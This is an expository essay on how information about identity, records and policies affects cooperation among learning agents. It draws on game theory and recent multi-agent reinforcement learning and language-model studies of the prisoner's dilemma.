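If the agent cannot see the type and both types enter, taking earns it ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5 on average. Sharing earns it 1, so the agent shares, and both types are right to enter. In this equilibrium, everyone earns 1. In another, worse equilibrium, nobody enters because the agent would assume that anyone who did was probably gullible.

If the agent can see the partner's type and the partner knows this, a gullible partner stays out, because the agent would get 2 by taking from it and only 1 by sharing. A watchful partner still enters, and the agent shares with it. The agent's average payoff falls to 0.5, the gullible partner's payoff falls from 1 to 0, and nobody gains. The agent would like to promise to share with everyone, but seeing the type would give it a reason to break that promise once a gullible partner entered.

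### Who knows that the agent knows

Free information cannot hurt a single decision-maker facing fixed policies, because it can ignore what it learns. Information can hurt the agent in the In/Out game because the partner changes its policy when it finds out that the agent can see its type. If the agent learned the type in secret, both types would still enter. The agent would take from the gullible partner and share with the watchful one, for an average of (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5.

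*The positive value of information* (Neyman, 1991) argues that the apparent harm comes from comparing equilibria of two different games. The proper comparison places both situations in one larger game, where the other players are unsure what the agent knows. In that game, refining a player's information cannot make that player worse off in equilibrium.

In the example, let q be the probability that the agent can see the partner's type, and suppose the partner knows only q. A gullible partner that enters gets 1 if the agent can't see its type and −1 if it can, an average of 1 − 2q, so it enters when q is below one half. The agent then earns 1.5 if it sees the type and 1 if it doesn't. When q is above one half, only watchful partners enter, and the agent averages 0.5 whether or not it sees the type. Seeing the type therefore never hurts the agent at a given q, but the agent earns less once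 q rises above one half, because its reputation for being able to identify partners keeps gullible ones out.

In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) study a "maven", someone who has information relevant to a game but does not play in it. They ask which outcomes the maven can bring about as the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players. In the In/Out game, publicly telling the agent its partner's type would lower the agent's average payoff by 0.5, so the agent would pay a maven up to that much to stay silent.

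How much the players' interests conflict also matters. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, analyse zero-sum games. In one of their examples, each player has two actions, and chance picks one of two games. In game A, the agent earns 1 only if both players choose action 1. In game B, it earns 1 if both choose the same action. It earns 0 otherwise. With equal chances of A and B, their formulas give these averages:

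| Who knows which game it is | Agent's average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Neither player | 1/3 |
| Only the agent | 1/2 |
| Both players | 1/4 |

Information that only the agent receives never lowers its equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game, even if the opponent knows that the agent has it. The agent keeps all its old strategies and gains new ones, while the opponent gains none. The agent does worse when both players learn which game they are playing, because the opponent can then always choose action 2 in game A and leave the agent with nothing.

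Teams whose members all want the same thing are at the other extreme. In *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999) consider games in which, with the better information, one combination of payoffs is best for everyone. They prove that no equilibrium with less information gives any player more than that combination does. This applies to a team with a single shared reward. None of its members has a reason to fear what a teammate knows, though the theorem does not guarantee that they will find the best outcome.

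### Agents that cooperate only without labels

The prisoner's dilemma lies between these extremes because the players can gain together, but each is tempted to exploit the other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round version with the payoffs used earlier: 1 each if both cooperate, 0 each if both defect, and 2 for the defector and −1 for the cooperator if only one defects.

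A learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. Each fixed opponent's policy was five random numbers between 0 and 1: its chance of cooperating in the first round, and its chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learning agents used a small recurrent network that took the whole history as input, and they were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

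Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. The first, A2C, is a standard actor-critic method. The second, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is their own. It trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward, starting with 200,000 recorded games between fixed opponents. To choose an action, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate each action's value, Q̂. It then adjusts its own predicted behaviour p in favour of better actions:

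π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp(0.01 · Q̂(h, a))

An action worth ten points more than another gains only about 11% in relative probability. This change builds up over 30 phases, in each of which the agent plays 20,000 new games and retrains the network on all the games so far.

With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, with ten runs for each condition:

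| Opponents in training | What the agent received about its opponent | Result between learning agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed and learning | History only | Cooperation |
| Fixed and learning | History and an identity label | Defection |
| Learning only | History only | Defection |

The label gave a fixed opponent's complete policy, listing the probability of every action in every situation. For a learning opponent, it was a row of zeros, which showed only that the opponent was a learner.

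### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the result as a chain of three steps and tested each step separately.

An agent that meets many unlabelled fixed opponents has to work out how each one behaves and adapt to it. PPI agents trained only against fixed opponents learned to do this, and approached the best response to each test opponent within a single episode.

**Extortion.** An opponent can influence an agent that adapts to it. Suppose an extortionate player cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 and gains an average of 5/7 × 2 = 1.43 in the next round, so its best response is to cooperate until the last round. It then averages 0.43 per round, while the extortionate player averages 1.29. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a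 new one against it. The new agent learned to take the larger share of the reward in a similar way.

**Mutual shaping.** When two fixed players both follow the 5/7 rule, cooperation soon dies out and both earn 0. But either would earn more by cooperating more, since the other would reward it. Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within episodes, each drew the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced the change.

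In the full experiment, the same agent plays both parts. Its memory lets it adapt quickly within an episode, which makes it vulnerable to extortion. It also learns slowly, over many episodes, how to extort others. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort each other early in an episode and then cooperated more. They mostly defected against fixed opponents that did not reciprocate.

The third step has good support for PPI but weaker support for A2C, even though both methods reached cooperation in the full experiment. The extortionate A2C agent earned about 1.25 per round against the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 for PPI, and the irregular pattern of play suggests that it had found a particular weakness in its opponent. When two such A2C agents trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues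 attribute to unstable training.

### Does the explanation hold?

The agents with labels could have ignored them and played exactly like the agents without labels, so their defection shows only that training led them to a different policy, not that labels made cooperation impossible. In the In/Out game, the partner reasons about what the agent will do with its knowledge. Here, the label changes what both agents learn, so no such reasoning is necessary.

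The label also combined two kinds of information, either of which could have caused the defection. It identified the policy of each fixed opponent, so agents no longer had to infer it. It also separated fixed opponents from learners, so agents could learn to play differently against each group without carrying habits from one to the other. Telling agents only whether their opponent was a learner would test the second possibility. If they still defected, the loss of inference about fixed opponents could not be the whole cause.

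The three main results also fit a simpler explanation without extortion, in which agents learn to cooperate because some random opponents reward it. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and an opponent's cooperation in the next round raises it by 2, so the agent gains on average if cooperating makes the opponent's cooperation more than 50 percentage points more likely. Among random opponents that react only to the agent's last move, one in eight meets this condition. An agent could learn from these opponents to return cooperation and then treat unlabelled learners the same way. It would have no reason to do so if the learners were labelled, and it would never pick up the habit without fixed opponents. The staged experiments show that extortion can produce cooperation, but not that it did so in the full experiment. A more direct test would be to prevent extortion in the full experiment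 and see whether the agents still cooperated.

In the run without fixed opponents, Weis and colleagues also replaced PPI's initial recordings with games of purely random actions, so the network lost its early exposure to opponents that react. The A2C agents had no such recordings, so their result is clearer evidence than PPI's that varied opponents matter.

Other models show that variety can support cooperation among much simpler players. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) varied how fast members of a population learn. Populations with more varied learning rates reached generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, even when the benefit of cooperation was too small for more uniform populations to reach it. Outcomes were mixed with 10 players, but with 1,000 a sharp boundary separated games that ended in cooperation from those that ended in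 constant defection. In the evolutionary model of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), more frequent mutation also favours cooperation in large populations, until mutation becomes too frequent and cooperation falls sharply. Neither result explains why an identity label would destroy cooperation, but both make it less certain that varied opponents promote cooperation only by forcing agents to infer who they face.

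The closest independent evidence on labels comes from Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*. They trained 32 agents to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent chose its partner and its move based on the other agent's last 1, 5 or 10 actions. In half the settings, the agents also saw an index number identifying the other agent. Each setting had 20 runs of 200,000 rounds.

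Without the index, final mutual cooperation did not differ significantly between short and long records. With the index, it was below 0.3 when the record held only one past action and above 0.5 when it held 5 or 10. The confidence intervals for 5 and 10 actions overlapped with those of the settings without an index. This does not prove that the index had no effect with longer records, but any effect was much smaller than with one past action.

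Son and colleagues think that the index makes learning easier for defectors than for cooperators. A defector attracts few partners and only has to learn to exploit the agents it selects, while a cooperator attracts many and has to learn separately for each index number whether to punish that agent. With a longer record, agents can instead learn one rule for all partners, such as defecting against anyone who has often defected.

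This supports the finding that labels can reduce cooperation, but it is not a replication. The index is an arbitrary number attached to another learner, whereas Weis and colleagues' label gave the whole policy of a fixed opponent. Seeing a few more past actions also largely restored cooperation in Son and colleagues' study, while Weis and colleagues' labelled agents defected even though they could see the entire episode.

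### A name, a record or a policy

In practice, "identity" can mean several things, and they give another agent very different information.

| What others learn | What it tells them at a first meeting | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A name or index | Nothing about behaviour, unless they already have information linked to it | The agent may change its name, or its policy may change while the name stays the same |
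| A record of past actions | How the agent behaved in earlier situations | Different policies can leave the same record |
| The policy itself | How the agent would act in any situation, if they can work this out | The agent may run something other than what it showed |

A name is useful mainly because others can attach a record to it. The record loses its value if agents can take new names without penalty. Suppose everyone in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates with any name that has no defections on its record. An agent that keeps its name and cooperates earns 1 per round, while one that defects and takes a new name after every round earns 2. Each name change would have to reduce the defector's payoff by more than 1 for cooperation to earn more.

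*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each instance of a deployed AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others can look up before dealing with it. A session's identifier has no record when the session begins. Identifying the whole model instead would provide a long record, but the same model can behave differently under another operator's instructions or after an update. An agent that relies on the old record may be confident about a policy that is no longer in use.

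The In/Out game also suggests a need for care about whose information an identifier exposes. If every agent could see which partners were gullible, the gullible ones would stay away. A record of which agents take from their partners would be more useful, because it would give agents a reason to share.

A record of past actions can help exploiters as well as cooperators. In Son and colleagues' settings without an index, mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds when agents saw one past action, but peaked only after about 100,000 when they saw five or ten. Exploiters could use the longer records to pick out partners that always cooperated, because agents that retaliate have some defections in theirs. A single cooperative action could come from either kind of agent. Cooperation recovered only once most of the partners that always cooperated had learned to retaliate.

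Agents can also pool what they know. In Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each of ten agents keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0. At each step, the method, called COOPER, works as follows:

1. The agent combines its neighbours' scores with its own.
2. It meets a randomly assigned partner and chooses an action based on what it observes and the combined scores.
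3. It revises its partner's score in light of their last two interactions.

The agents learn how to score others and how to use the scores mainly from the game's rewards, without being told what a high score means or which actions deserve one. One part of training also pulls each agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores. Song and colleagues report that cooperation and shared scoring rules emerged together when all the agents used the method, and that the method also adapted to groups with existing rules. In their design, agents pass on their actual scores and keep fixed index numbers, which excludes false gossip and changes of name, two obvious ways to attack a reputation system.

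For language models, repeated play with the same partner seems to help more than reputation does. *CoopEval* (2026) compared several arrangements in a prisoner's dilemma. The models' average payoff was 1.10 with no arrangement to encourage cooperation, 1.77 with repeated play, and 1.41 and 1.36 with two versions of reputation. Results varied widely between models. Reputation more than doubled GPT-4o's payoff, from 0.72 to 1.58 or 1.59 depending on the version, but one of the two Gemini models scored 1.17 without it and 1.13 or 1.09 with it. Payoffs also depend on how the other models play, so these figures do not show how well each model used the information.

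Players who can read each other's policies can cooperate even in a single round. Moshe Tennenholtz described this in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's text as input. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 1. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 0, so neither gains by switching.

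In the In/Out game, a readable policy would undo the harm from seeing the type. If the agent submitted a policy that shares with everyone, a gullible partner could read it and enter, and the agent would earn 1 again instead of 0.5. This works because the partner needs to know how the agent will use its information, and it can learn that by reading a policy that the agent cannot change afterwards.

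Comparing texts is fragile, since one extra space makes two programs count as different. It is also of little use for neural networks, whose policies consist of millions or billions of numbers that are hard to interpret. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues instead give each player only a single number that measures how similar the two policies are. They prove that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code, and their experiments show that simple machine-learning methods can learn to cooperate this way.

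The measure has to detect defectors often enough to make defection unprofitable. Suppose both players in a single-round prisoner's dilemma see the same signal, "similar" or "different". Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 2. If the signal is wrong about two identical policies 10% of the time, two players who cooperate only when it shows "similar" earn 0.9 each on average. Against one of these players, a player who always defects earns 2(1 − d) on average, where d is the probability that the signal correctly shows "different". Defection is therefore unprofitable only if d is at least 0.55.

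A language model's instructions can also state whom it will play. Olivia Long and Carter Teplica tested this in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), using a repeated public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. They told four models that they were playing against either another AI agent or themselves. This significantly changed how much the models cooperated.

Telling a model that its opponent is a copy of itself may help it predict the opponent, if it can predict itself. The statement gives it no record or policy to inspect. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, evidential decision theory would then recommend cooperating with the copy, while causal decision theory would still recommend defecting. Two copies may also choose differently, despite sharing a network, if they have different instructions or have seen different things.
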